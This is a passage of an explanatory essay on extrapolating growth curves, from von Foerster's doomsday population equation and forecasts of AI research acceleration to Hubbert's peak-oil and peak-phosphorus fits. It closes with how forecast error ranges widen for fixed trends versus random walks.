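| Year | Curve (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Curve compared with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | −8% |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | −12% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.32 | −5% |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.15 | +12% |
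| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.99 | +56% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.84 | 3.4 times too high |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 12 times too high |

World population was ahead of the doomsday curve until the mid-1990s. *Population Question Revisited* (Moffett, 1994) put it at about 5.6 billion, the same as the curve's value for that year. *End of the Population Explosion?* (Discover, 1997) reported 5.8 billion, by which time the curve had reached 6.2 billion.

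These checks compare population levels, but a hyperbola differs from an exponential in its growth rate, and the fitted growth rate became inaccurate much earlier than the fitted level.

| Decade | Growth on the curve (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970s | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980s | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1990s | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 2000s | 4.7 | 1.3 |

In the 1960s the population grew faster than the curve and rose above it. The population's growth rate then began to fall while the curve's kept rising, and around 1975 it dropped below the curve's. The population stayed above the curve for about twenty more years, and during that time the forecast looked successful in every comparison of population levels.

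The hyperbola's agreement with actual population until 1994 was also weak evidence for it, because a plain exponential did about as well. Continuing the 1950s growth rate of 1.9% a year from 1960 would have given 5.7 billion people for 1994. The same projection gives 9.3 billion for 2020, which is 19% too high.

The error range on the doomsday date doesn't explain the curve's failure either. Moving the date 5.5 years later, with the other two parameters unchanged, still gives 14.8 billion people for 2020.

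### The dispute in *Science*

In March 1961, *Science* printed critical letters from Robertson, Bond and Cronkite, from Howland and from Shinbrot, with a reply by von Foerster and colleagues. An exchange with the demographer Ansley Coale followed in June. One of the letters *Science* sent von Foerster for a reply was a joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's papers that he had written a withering rebuttal before he learned this, and had to revise it in a hurry.

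The mathematician James Serrin revisited the doomsday fit in 1975 with *Is "Doomsday" on Target?*, and the systems scientist Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in 1987. The curve was 12% too low in 1975 and 8% too low in 1987, so population was still ahead of it, but by a shrinking margin.

Umpleby later described the argument as a scientific revolution in the making. In his account, demographers worked from fertility and mortality and assumed stability, while natural scientists also considered people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources, and saw instability in the data. Two thousand years of rising growth rates show that the instability was real, but the demographers' method produced better forecasts. In 1957 the UN projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, within 3% of the outcome, because working from births lets a forecaster assume that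 families will get smaller.

Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the last part of the paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, which it says would mean cutting the birth rate to about half. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Most of that fall came from parents' own decisions, whereas von Foerster's paper had considered measures such as heavy taxes on large families.

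### Was it a forecast at all?

As 13 November 2026 approached, several writers argued that checking the prediction misses the point. One was Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who had discussed the paper with von Foerster. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, a reply to an article in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, Rocha (2026) says that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. He says it was meant to show that a model with fixed behaviour is hopeless for a system that adapts, and that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did. TIME had reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite.

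MacEachern is less sure whether the paper was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. The archive doesn't show which it was, and he notes that von Foerster never broke character in his replies to critics.

The paper reads most naturally as a warning, which fits the authors' 1962 reply about projections and forecasts. Yet it also expresses considerable confidence that its principle of "adequate technology" will hold for at least three more generations, and says the authors can predict doomsday to within about ten years. Readers such as Umpleby reasonably took those statements as claims to test. A forecaster deciding whether to fit a hyperbola to something else also doesn't need to know what von Foerster privately meant.

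### More people, more ideas

A hyperbolic fit matters more if some process could produce a hyperbola. *Binary Population Growth Processes*, by the physicist Fowler (1983), built on the same finding that population growth depends on the square of the population. The best-known explanation is in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993).

Kremer argues that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, because each person has some chance of inventing something and everybody can use an invention at no extra cost. He also argues that for most of history people had more children whenever food allowed, so better technology soon led to a larger population at roughly the same standard of living. Together, these make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

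Kremer also used a test that didn't depend on fitting a curve. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 the regions did rank in the same order by technology and population density as by land area. But four regions are a small sample, and the Old World also had more plants and animals suitable for farming.

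In this theory, the loop can break if people stop turning extra income into extra children. In Kremer's full model, fertility falls once people are rich enough, so the growth rate peaks and then declines, as it did after the 1960s. New ideas no longer lead to faster population growth, though a larger population may still produce more ideas.

Other explanations can fit the same data. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) refitted the population series from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found slow exponential growth that gradually sped up and became hyperbolic only from about 1700, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, but population has departed from it this century. The curve he uses to cover both the hyperbolic growth and the departure from it has population peaking in 2030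 instead, while the UN expects the peak in the 2080s. Yakovenko's date depends on his choice of a symmetric function, because the data so far cover only the rise before the peak.

### World output and the weakness of ancient data

David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to the economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible paths instead of one curve. In the median path, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that economic growth is unstable over the long run, and thought AI was the most likely way for the old acceleration to resume.

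Later that year the researcher Ben Garfinkel objected, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that the ancient data are too weak to show hyperbolic growth. Economists estimate early output largely by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at income per person. Past growth might instead have been a series of exponentials, slow in farming societies and much faster after the Industrial Revolution, with transitions in between.

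A hyperbola is very hard to tell apart from a chain of exponentials. If each exponential covers one doubling and meets the hyperbola at both ends, the chain is never more than about 6% away from it, less than the typical error of 7% in the doomsday fit. If each covers two doublings, the largest gap is about 26%. Historians' estimates of the world population in AD 1 differ by far more than that, from about 170 million to over 300 million. The doomsday curve gives 95 million, well below all of them.

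The choice matters because only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a fixed date. If growth came in a series of exponentials, another acceleration would need a new cause, like farming or industry, and we can't tell from past data when one will arrive. Recent data, which are much better, favour Garfinkel. World output grew about 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown closer to 3% since, whereas a hyperbola's growth rate would have risen. Roodman's case therefore rests mostly on the older figures and on Kremer's mechanism. Both could still be right about the distant past, and the mechanism would start working again if spending could increase the number of researchers without waiting for population growth.

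### Shrinking doubling times in AI forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research. One of the models behind its dates extrapolated METR's time horizons, with a large share of the probability on a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the whole infinite series of doublings takes 10D months. With a first doubling of four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. Reaching a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) takes about 22 months from a start of one hour and 30 months from a start of one minute, a difference of only 8 months. With a constant doubling time of four months, the lower start would add 24 months.

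The blogger titotal, a physicist, criticised this in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He argued that the starting point hardly affected the forecast, which therefore depended mostly on the assumed 10%, and that the curve run backwards matched METR's earlier measurements poorly. The first point is a property of the curve, as the figures above show.

There is still a reasonable case for the curve. Unlike an infinite population, an infinite time horizon is possible, because it only means that the AI system can do tasks of any length that people can do. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one, so later doublings could well be easier. METR's doubling time did shorten, from about seven months to three or four. But if it had kept shrinking by 10% per doubling from 3.5 months, it would have been about 2.3 months a year later,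 whereas the latest reported figure is 3.6 months. This comparison is rough because the new figure comes partly from a different set of tasks.

### Extrapolating a speed-up in AI research

In November 2026 a measurement gave the idea more support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the AI company Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures. On an index of many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

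Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She first works out how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress in capabilities. That progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Each new idea is also harder to find than the last, so she puts the required speedup at about tenfold today.

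Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. That agreement is weak support, since METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier survey of the company's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

The doomsday equation also converts a speed-up into a date. Suppose the pace of progress, r, doubles each time the models improve by some fixed amount. Faster progress then brings the next doubling sooner, and dr/dt is proportional to r². As with population, 1/r falls in a straight line to zero. If the pace rises from 1 to r in one year, it becomes infinite after a further 1/(r − 1) years.

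| Pace after one year (old pace = 1) | Where the figure comes from | Further time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of the alternative analyses | 10 years |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 2.5 years |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 1.1 years |
| 2.9 | Highest of the alternative analyses | 6 months |

This calculation is simpler than Cotra's, but the main estimate leads to much the same conclusion. The four figures in the table all come from one report, yet they put infinity anywhere from 2027 to 2036, so the data do little to fix the date. The calculation treats the estimate as the pace at the end of the year. If 1.9 was the average over the year, the remaining time falls from 13 months to under four.

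A single ratio also can't show whether the speed-up compounds. The pace may have doubled once, as a structural break, and stayed there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could support an even milder explanation, in which progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and was otherwise unchanged. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, and including them did raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. That is evidence that the pace has been faster since the jump, but not that it is still rising.

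The case for compounding therefore depends on the mechanism. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two opposing effects. Better software gives a company more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further, but each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is stronger than the second, and the paper finds that it probably is. This is Kremer's loop, except that better technology adds researchers faster, because a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the computers to run it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

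The loop is most likely to break at computing power, as the population loop did at fertility. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means computing power for experiments. With compute fixed, ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast and a hundred times the labour makes it 12.6 times as fast, so labour alone gives diminishing returns. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Counting that expansion cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. If half of the 1.9 estimate's gain is due to AI, the pace from AI alone is 1.45 and the time to infinity doubles to 2.2 years. Chips and power stations also can't be copied like software, so a loop that needs more of them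 each time can't run much faster than companies can build them.

A second measurement of the pace would help more than a better fit to the first. On the compounding curve, a pace of 1.9 in October 2026 rises to about 3.5 by April 2027, whereas after a one-time break it would still be 1.9. The pace is the figure to check because the population curve's growth rate was wrong two decades before its population level was.

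## Curves that peak and decline: forecasting oil and mineral production

Oil output rises, peaks and eventually falls to zero as fields run dry, instead of levelling off at a ceiling. An S-curve can still describe the total oil extracted so far, which stops growing when the oil is gone. In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert used this reasoning to forecast when American oil and gas output would peak. Oil output peaked in 1970, matching one of his two curves, and people have since applied the method to world oil, natural gas and phosphate rock. But American oil output has been above its 1970 peak every year since 2018.

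### A bell with a fixed area

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, started from the fact that yearly output of any finite resource is zero before extraction begins and after it ends, and that the area under the output curve is the total amount extracted. American crude oil output had grown 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930. With output growing at that rate, the 97.5 billion barrels that Hubbert thought remained at the start of 1956 would have lasted only about 18 years.

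Hubbert drew the curves by hand, on a grid where each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels. An estimated total of 150 billion barrels meant six rectangles under the curve, and past output already filled a little more than two. Output was still rising, and old fields take decades to decline, so with fewer than four rectangles left, he could not move the peak much.

Hubbert added a formula three years later. Cumulative output, Q, follows a logistic curve whose ceiling, K, is the total that people will ever extract, which geologists call the ultimately recoverable resource. Yearly output, P, is the slope of that curve:

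P = r × Q × (1 − Q/K)

Here r is the initial growth rate. Output peaks at r × K/4 when half the total has been extracted, then falls as fast as it rose, so a plot of P against time is a symmetrical bell curve with an area of K under it.

Hubbert wrote in 1956 that output could pass through "one or several maxima", and did not claim that every region would follow a single symmetrical bell curve. His example was Illinois, where output peaked around 1910 and again, much higher, in 1940, after seismographs had located fields that geologists could not find from the surface.

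### The forecasts of 1956

Hubbert based his totals for recoverable oil on geologists' estimates, not on the fitted curve. According to the petroleum engineer Towler, he asked Wallace Pratt and Lewis Weeks for their figures. Weeks had put the recoverable oil under American land at 110 billion barrels. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because he thought it was too low given recent output, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. Pratt independently estimated about 144 billion barrels of crude oil.

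With an assumed total of 150 billion barrels, Hubbert's curve peaked around 1965. He also tried 200 billion, which added as much oil as eight fields the size of East Texas, a giant field found in 1930, but delayed the peak by only five years, to about 1970. The famous 1970 date therefore came from the higher total, which Hubbert had included in case his main estimate was too low.

It was still a good forecast for fourteen years ahead, and better than the official view. In 1961 a US Geological Survey study put the total at 580 billion barrels and concluded that the size of the resource would not limit output for at least 10 to 20 years, but output peaked in 1970.

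For natural gas, Hubbert used Pratt's total of 850 trillion cubic feet, which gave a peak of about 14 trillion a year around 1970. He noticed that Pratt's figure for gas consumption in 1975 was too high to fit under the curve, but he kept the total. Gas output reached a peak in 1973, close to the forecast date, but at about 22 trillion cubic feet it was more than 50% above the forecast. By the mid-1990s the country had already produced 850 trillion. Output reached a record 39 trillion cubic feet in 2025, according to the EIA, nearly three times Hubbert's maximum.

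### American oil after the peak

Hubbert's oil forecast covered the lower 48 states (all but Alaska and Hawaii). The table compares their output, including offshore fields, with a logistic curve that uses Hubbert's larger total of 200 billion barrels and peaks in 1970 at 3 billion barrels a year, about the height of the curve he drew.

| Year | Logistic (million barrels a day) | Actual output (million barrels a day) | Logistic compared with output |
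|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 8.2 | 9.4 | −13% |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 7.0 | +7% |
| 1990 | 5.8 | 5.6 | +5% |
| 2000 | 4.0 | 4.9 | −18% |
| 2008 | 2.8 | 4.3 | −36% |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 12.8 | −91% |

The logistic curve matched US crude output very closely for the first twenty years of the decline. The decline then slowed, and by 2008, before shale drilling had much effect, output was more than 50% above the curve. Resilience's *The US crude production peak is not symmetrical* attributes the slow decline to deep-water drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, fracturing of dense rock and the injection of carbon dioxide into old fields.

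Total American output, including Alaska's, fell from 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to 5.0 million in 2008. Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to extract oil from shale and other dense rock that ordinary wells could not drain. According to the EIA, the country produced 4.96 billion barrels in 2025, or 13.6 million a day, 41% more than in 1970. Alaska explains little of this increase, since it supplied 3% of the 2024 total, according to EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition*. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (September 2026) forecast 13.8 million barrels a day for 2026.

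The assumption of a fixed total failed. The lower 48 states passed 200 billion barrels of cumulative output around 2016, and their yearly output has grown since then. Hubbert had counted about 1,000 billion barrels in American oil shale, but as a separate fuel. That shale contains solid organic matter that producers must heat to make oil. The recent boom came from liquid oil in dense rock, which his total for crude oil did not allow for.

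### Letting the curve find the total

After 1956 the experts' estimates of the American total spread far apart, and Hubbert looked for ways to get the total from the production figures themselves. Dividing the equation for yearly output by Q gives a straight line:

P/Q = r − (r/K) × Q

The analyst plots yearly output divided by cumulative output against cumulative output, and extends the line until it crosses the horizontal axis at the total, K. This method, now known as Hubbert linearization, is popular because it needs only production figures and a ruler. The same chart of growth rate against size also shows whether a logistic is worth trying.

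The crossing point depends heavily on which years are included. The estimates below use total American crude output for every fifth year, starting from Hubbert's count of about 53 billion barrels extracted by the end of 1955.

| Years included | Total from the fitted line (billion barrels) |
|---|---|
| 1955 to 1965 | 160 |
| 1955 to 1970 | 240 |
| 1955 to 1985 | 230 |
| 1975 to 1985 | 300 |
| 1955 to 2005 | 230 |
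| 2005 to 2025 | None, because the line slopes upward |

Adding the 1970 point to the first three raises the estimated total by half. The three points from 1975 to 1985 give 300 billion barrels because oil from Alaska was slowing the decline. The longer windows ending in 1985 and 2005 give the same total, which an analyst in 2005 could have taken as confirmation, but the country had exceeded that total by the end of 2025, when it had produced about 258 billion barrels.

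R-squared does not help in choosing among estimates of the total oil that will ever be produced. The energy researchers Cutler Cleveland and Robert Kaufmann fitted logistic curves to American oil output up to 1988, assuming totals from 160 to 250 billion barrels. R-squared, adjusted for the number of parameters, varied only from 0.988 to 0.991 over that range.

Hubbert's last estimate of ultimately recoverable oil in the lower 48 states, made in 1982, was 162 billion barrels, slightly lower than his estimate of 170 billion ten years earlier. Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources*, note that cumulative US production through 2007 was already 21% above the 1982 estimate, though that production includes Alaska and the deep-water Gulf. They fitted a new logistic curve to crude oil and natural gas liquids together and got a total of 257 billion barrels,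 of which 227 billion had already been produced. Their fit left 30 billion barrels to be produced after 2007, but the country has since produced about 62 billion barrels of crude oil alone.

### Tests on many regions

The United States may be an unusual case because it has so much oil in shale. Sorrell and Speirs applied the method to ten oil-producing regions, which they kept anonymous because the data were confidential. They looked for stretches of years where the points formed a rough line and compared the totals estimated from earlier and later stretches. The estimates were consistent over time in only four regions.

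Their Region B shows how large the changes can be. Successive straight stretches gave totals of 14%, 67% and 559% of what the region had actually produced by 2007. The first two were impossibly low, but nobody could have known that when the points first lined up. Sorrell and Speirs suspected that the breaks came from mixing old onshore fields with newer offshore ones, so they fitted the two separately. The breaks remained. The offshore line gave 37% and then 211%, and the onshore line gave 39% and then 268%.

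They also fitted S-curves to the amount of oil discovered, because oil is discovered before it is produced and the discovery curve should be further along. For each region they compared a logistic curve with a Gompertz curve, whose growth slows more gradually.

| Region | R-squared, logistic | R-squared, Gompertz | Total from logistic | Total from Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.987 | 0.988 | 157% | 519% |
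| D | 0.999 | 0.999 | 108% | 144% |
| F | 0.970 | 0.968 | 135% | 236% |
| I | 0.971 | 0.981 | 97% | 98% |

The totals are percentages of the oil discovered by 2007. Across all ten regions, the two curves differed by an average of 0.001 in R-squared but by an average of 59 percentage points in their totals. The totals nearly agreed in regions like I, where discoveries had almost stopped, but even there they were slightly less than the oil already found. The logistic curve's total was below the oil already found in five of the ten regions.

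Sorrell and Speirs advise analysts to keep using curve-fitting, but to combine it with other methods. They think it works best in small areas with uniform geology and a long, steady history of exploration. They found that its errors are usually underestimates of the total, because a curve fitted to past fields leaves out regions and technologies that companies have yet to exploit.

Brandt (2006), in *Testing Hubbert*, examined the shape of the production curve rather than the total. He fitted six shapes to data from 139 regions, from single American states to the whole world. The shapes were a bell, a straight rise and fall, and an exponential rise and fall, each in a symmetrical and a lopsided version. He chose among them using a score that penalizes extra parameters, and inspected the close cases by eye.

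Sixteen regions suited none of the shapes. Iraq's output, for example, was too erratic, and Ohio's had peaks decades apart. Together with six borderline cases, including Saudi Arabia and the former Soviet Union, these regions accounted for 36% of world output. Among the three symmetrical shapes, the bell fit best most often, in 59 of the other 123 regions. But 74 regions had enough data after their peak to test the lopsided shapes too, and the symmetrical bell fit best in only five of them, compared with 25 for the lopsided exponential.

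Output rose faster than it fell in 67 of those 74 regions. The median rise was 7.8% a year and the median decline 2.6%. Twenty years after the peak, a region declining at 2.6% a year still produces 59% of its maximum. If it fell as fast as it had risen, it would produce 21%. A symmetrical bell curve can therefore give the right year for the peak and still greatly underestimate production in the decades after it.

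Brandt tested how well the shapes describe past production and does not claim to have tested forecasting. Before a peak, nobody has data on the decline, so he thinks a simple symmetrical curve may still be the reasonable choice, perhaps with a somewhat gentler fall. He also notes that American output was unusually symmetrical. Hubbert would almost certainly have done worse in another region, and a simple triangle would have fitted the American data about as well as the bell. His successful forecast of the 1970 peak is therefore weaker evidence for the logistic than it seems.

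Brandt found almost no relation between a region's size and how well the bell curve fitted. Some supporters of the method had expected it to work better for large regions, where the ups and downs of individual fields cancel out.

Hubbert's forecast for the world was much worse than his forecast for the United States. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a peak of 12.5 billion a year around 2000. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* reports that world output passed 12.5 billion barrels a year in 1966 and that cumulative output passed 1,250 billion in 2011. The paper also refits the logistic to data up to 2016. The straight-line method gives a total of 1,740 billion barrels and fitting the S-curve directly gives 1,922 billion, both far below the roughly 3,100 billion barrels already extracted or in proven reserves. The direct fit looks very good on a chart, but it puts the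 world peak in 2001, when output was still rising.

### Peak phosphorus

Plants need phosphorus, and no other element can replace it. Most phosphorus fertilizer comes from mined phosphate rock, which is finite. In 2009 Dana Cordell, Jan-Olof Drangert and Stuart White applied Hubbert's approach to phosphate rock in *The Story of Phosphorus*. Like Hubbert in 1956, they set the total recoverable amount independently of the curve fit, in their case by adding published reserves to past output. Their curve peaks around 2033.

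The forecast date of peak phosphate production depended on the reserve estimate. Mines had produced roughly 7 billion tonnes of phosphate rock by 2009 and were adding about 160 million tonnes a year. In early 2010 the US Geological Survey listed 16 billion tonnes of reserves, and a logistic curve fitted to those figures peaks around 2034. A year later the Survey raised its reserve figure to 65 billion tonnes, mainly because of a much higher estimate for Morocco. With the same production figures, the calculation then gives a peak around 2097. Cordell and colleagues also moved their forecast later, to around 2070.

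Fitting the curve to production history alone avoids the disputed reserves, but the forecasts may be unreliable when the data cover only part of the bell. In *Extrapolating Phosphorus Production to Estimate Resource Reserves* (2011), David Vaccari and Nikolay Strigul calculated how wide the confidence intervals for total production and the peak year become in that case. They concluded that the fits for phosphate rock could not reliably predict either one.

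Vaccari and Strigul added that Hubbert's curve had worked for resources that had alternatives. American refiners could buy foreign oil when domestic wells became too expensive, so domestic output could decline without the country running short. Farmers have no alternative to phosphorus. If phosphorus became scarce, they would probably pay more and mining companies would mine lower-grade rock, which could keep output above the bell curve for a long time. They recommended including population growth, known resources and economic conditions in the forecast.

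Cordell and colleagues had accepted that the exact date was open to dispute. They were more concerned that the remaining rock was declining in quality and becoming more expensive to mine. That argument does not depend on a bell curve, and a later peak does not refute it.

### Finite stocks and dated peaks

Defenders of Hubbert respond to the failed forecasts by arguing that the amount of oil in the ground is finite, so output must peak at some point. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's model* (2005) warns against concluding from these failures that we need not worry about finite resources. Brandt also calls depletion a "very real phenomenon" and says he tested only the methods for predicting it.

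Production from a finite stock must peak, because output that never reached a maximum and declined would eventually use up any stock, however large. This is true whether the total is 200 billion barrels or ten times that, so it can't be used to predict the date of the peak. There can also be more than one peak. In Illinois, and now in the United States as a whole, oil production rose again after an earlier peak and decline.

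A stronger defence is that the peak date depends only weakly on the ceiling, as with other fast-growing S-curves. Adding a third to Hubbert's total for American oil delayed the forecast peak by five years. For the world, Sorrell and Speirs calculate that each extra billion barrels delays a logistic peak by 4.7 days, so 1,000 billion more would delay it by only about 13 years.

The uncertainty about the total is just as large. Sorrell and Speirs found credible estimates of the world's total conventional oil (oil that flows from ordinary wells) ranging from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels. Combined with different rates of growth and decline, these estimates put the peak between 2009 and 2031. Mohr and Evans, in *Peak Oil*, cite published peak dates from 2004 to 2047. A larger total also delays the peak longer when output grows slowly, because producers take longer to use up the extra resource.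 That is why the revision to reserves moved the phosphate peak by six decades.

Forecasters have sometimes stuck to a predicted peak date after the evidence turned against it. Towler criticises a 2010 book for still maintaining that world oil production had peaked in 2005, though output was rising. Its author cited the rapid rise in oil prices over those years. But a high price is weak evidence of a peak, since it also encourages companies to drill.

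### How price and technology change the total

The ultimately recoverable resource is the amount that people will ever find worth extracting, which can be far less than what is in the ground. In 1956 producers recovered only about a third of the oil in their fields. Hubbert expected that share to rise, but too slowly to affect the peak within 10 or 15 years. He was right about that period, but over seventy years better recovery and production from new kinds of rock changed the total.

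Reserves, the part of a resource that companies have located and can profitably extract at current prices, can't serve as the fixed total either. American companies had 30 billion barrels of proven crude oil reserves at the start of 1956 and have since produced about 205 billion. As they used up reserves, they found new fields, got more out of old ones and learned to exploit rock they had previously ignored. Resilience notes that American reserves had stayed at about ten years' worth of output for fifty years.

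New technology can speed up extraction without increasing the total amount of oil recovered. In 1986, operators of the Forties field in the North Sea introduced enhanced recovery, which injects fluids to push out more oil. Output rose for a while, but Sorrell and Speirs report that the estimated total hardly changed. At Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, similar methods seem to have raised output but made the later decline steeper. Forecasters can therefore mistake a temporary rise in output for a larger resource.

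Shale has added to the total so far, and how much more it adds will depend on prices and well productivity. Oil & Gas Journal's *US crude output sets new record in 2025, Permian leads growth* reports that output rose 3% that year, though the number of active drilling rigs in the lower 48 states fell 5%.

Even a forecast one year ahead can change quickly. In January 2026 the EIA (2026) expected American output to fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027. By July it expected 14.2 million, because of higher oil prices and better shale wells, according to JPT's *US crude output hits new high in 2025* (2026). The difference is about 330 million barrels over the year.

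## How wide the range of a forecast should be

Between January and July 2026 the EIA raised its forecast of American oil output in 2027 by 7%. A forecast for decades ahead needs a range wide enough for much larger errors. How much larger depends on whether shocks to the series fade or last, which is rarely clear from a chart of past data.

### A fixed line and a random walk

Suppose the logarithm of a quantity has climbed in a roughly straight line for twenty years. There may be a fixed line behind it, which each year's value misses by a random amount that has no effect on the next year:

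y(t) = a + μ × t + e(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, a is the height of the line at the start, μ is its slope and e(t) is the deviation in year t. Or the series may be a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where n(t) is that year's shock. Adding up the steps gives a starting value, plus μ × t, plus the sum of every shock so far. A dry summer spoils one harvest and leaves the next alone, which suits the fixed line. A factory that finds a cheaper process keeps it, which suits the random walk.

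Over twenty years, a random walk can look the same as deviations around a fixed line. A random walk with yearly shocks of 10% typically strays about 12% from a straight line fitted to it, and 10% deviations around a fixed line leave almost the same scatter. The random walk tends to stay on one side of the line for several years at a time, but twenty points are too few to make that clear. Formal tests don't help much either. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) judged most of their cost series much too short for such tests, as the series often had only 15 or 20 points.

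### How each error grows with the horizon

A forecast from the fixed line can be wrong because the future year has a deviation of its own, and because the analyst has put the line in slightly the wrong place. With n yearly values, the variance of the error h years ahead is

σ² × [1 + 1/n + (h + (n − 1)/2)² / S], where S = n(n² − 1)/12

and σ is the standard deviation of the deviations. The 1 stands for the future year's own deviation, and 1/n for the error in the line's height. The last term is the error in the slope, which matters more the further the forecast lies from the middle of the window.

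For the random walk, the variance is

K² × (h + h²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m is the number of yearly changes in the window. Each future year adds a new shock that never fades, which gives the h. The h²/m comes from the drift. Its estimate is the average of m changes, so it has a standard error of K/√m, and the forecast multiplies that error by h.

The table shows the results of both formulas for 21 yearly values (20 changes), with σ and K both set to 10%. Each entry is the factor by which the 95% range extends above and below the central forecast.

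| Horizon | Fixed line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 20 years | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 30 years | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 50 years | 1.6 | 13 |

If the central forecast for thirty years ahead is 100, the fixed line gives a range of 71 to 141 and the random walk gives 18 to 546. One year ahead, the two ranges are almost identical.

More than half of the random walk's variance at thirty years comes from error in the estimated drift. In a fixed line, all 21 points inform the slope, and its standard error is 0.36 percentage points a year. The random walk's drift is estimated as the total change divided by the number of years, so it depends only on the first and last points, and its standard error is 2.2 percentage points a year. Monthly data would not reduce this error, since the end points would stay the same, and halving it would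 take a window four times as long. Once the horizon is longer than the window, the error in the drift adds more variance than the accumulated shocks, which is a good reason to distrust a fifty-year forecast from twenty years of data.

### Correlated residuals and false precision

An analyst who fits a line to a random walk and uses the textbook formula will be far too confident in the slope. In the example, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.45 points a year, but the fitted slope varies by about 2.4 points a year from one such random walk to another. The formula treats the 21 residuals as independent, but each one mostly repeats the one before, so they provide far less evidence than the formula assumes.

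In 1974 Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random walks and regressed one on the other. The usual significance test, which should find a false relation 5% of the time, found one in about three-quarters of the trials. Granger and Newbold suggested being suspicious of a regression whenever its R-squared is higher than its Durbin–Watson statistic, which is near 2 if neighbouring residuals are unrelated and near 0 if they are almost equal. The rule is easy to apply to a fitted trend, but a trend that passes can still forecast badly. The fit to the seven American census counts passes easily, with a Durbin–Watson statistic of about 1.7, and the forecast from it failed.

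In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested whether fourteen long annual series for the American economy, including output, wages and prices, follow a random walk. They could reject a random walk only for the unemployment rate. If they were right, a recession lowers output permanently, and the ranges economists had drawn around fitted growth lines were much too narrow. Perron later retested these series with a break in 1929, and most of them then appeared to fluctuate around a stable trend line.

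The dispute matters less for long-range forecasts, because a line that breaks every few decades needs a range that widens with the horizon, just as a random walk does. The narrow column of the table is suitable only for a forecaster who believes the line is fixed and will not break.

### Medians and means on a logarithmic scale

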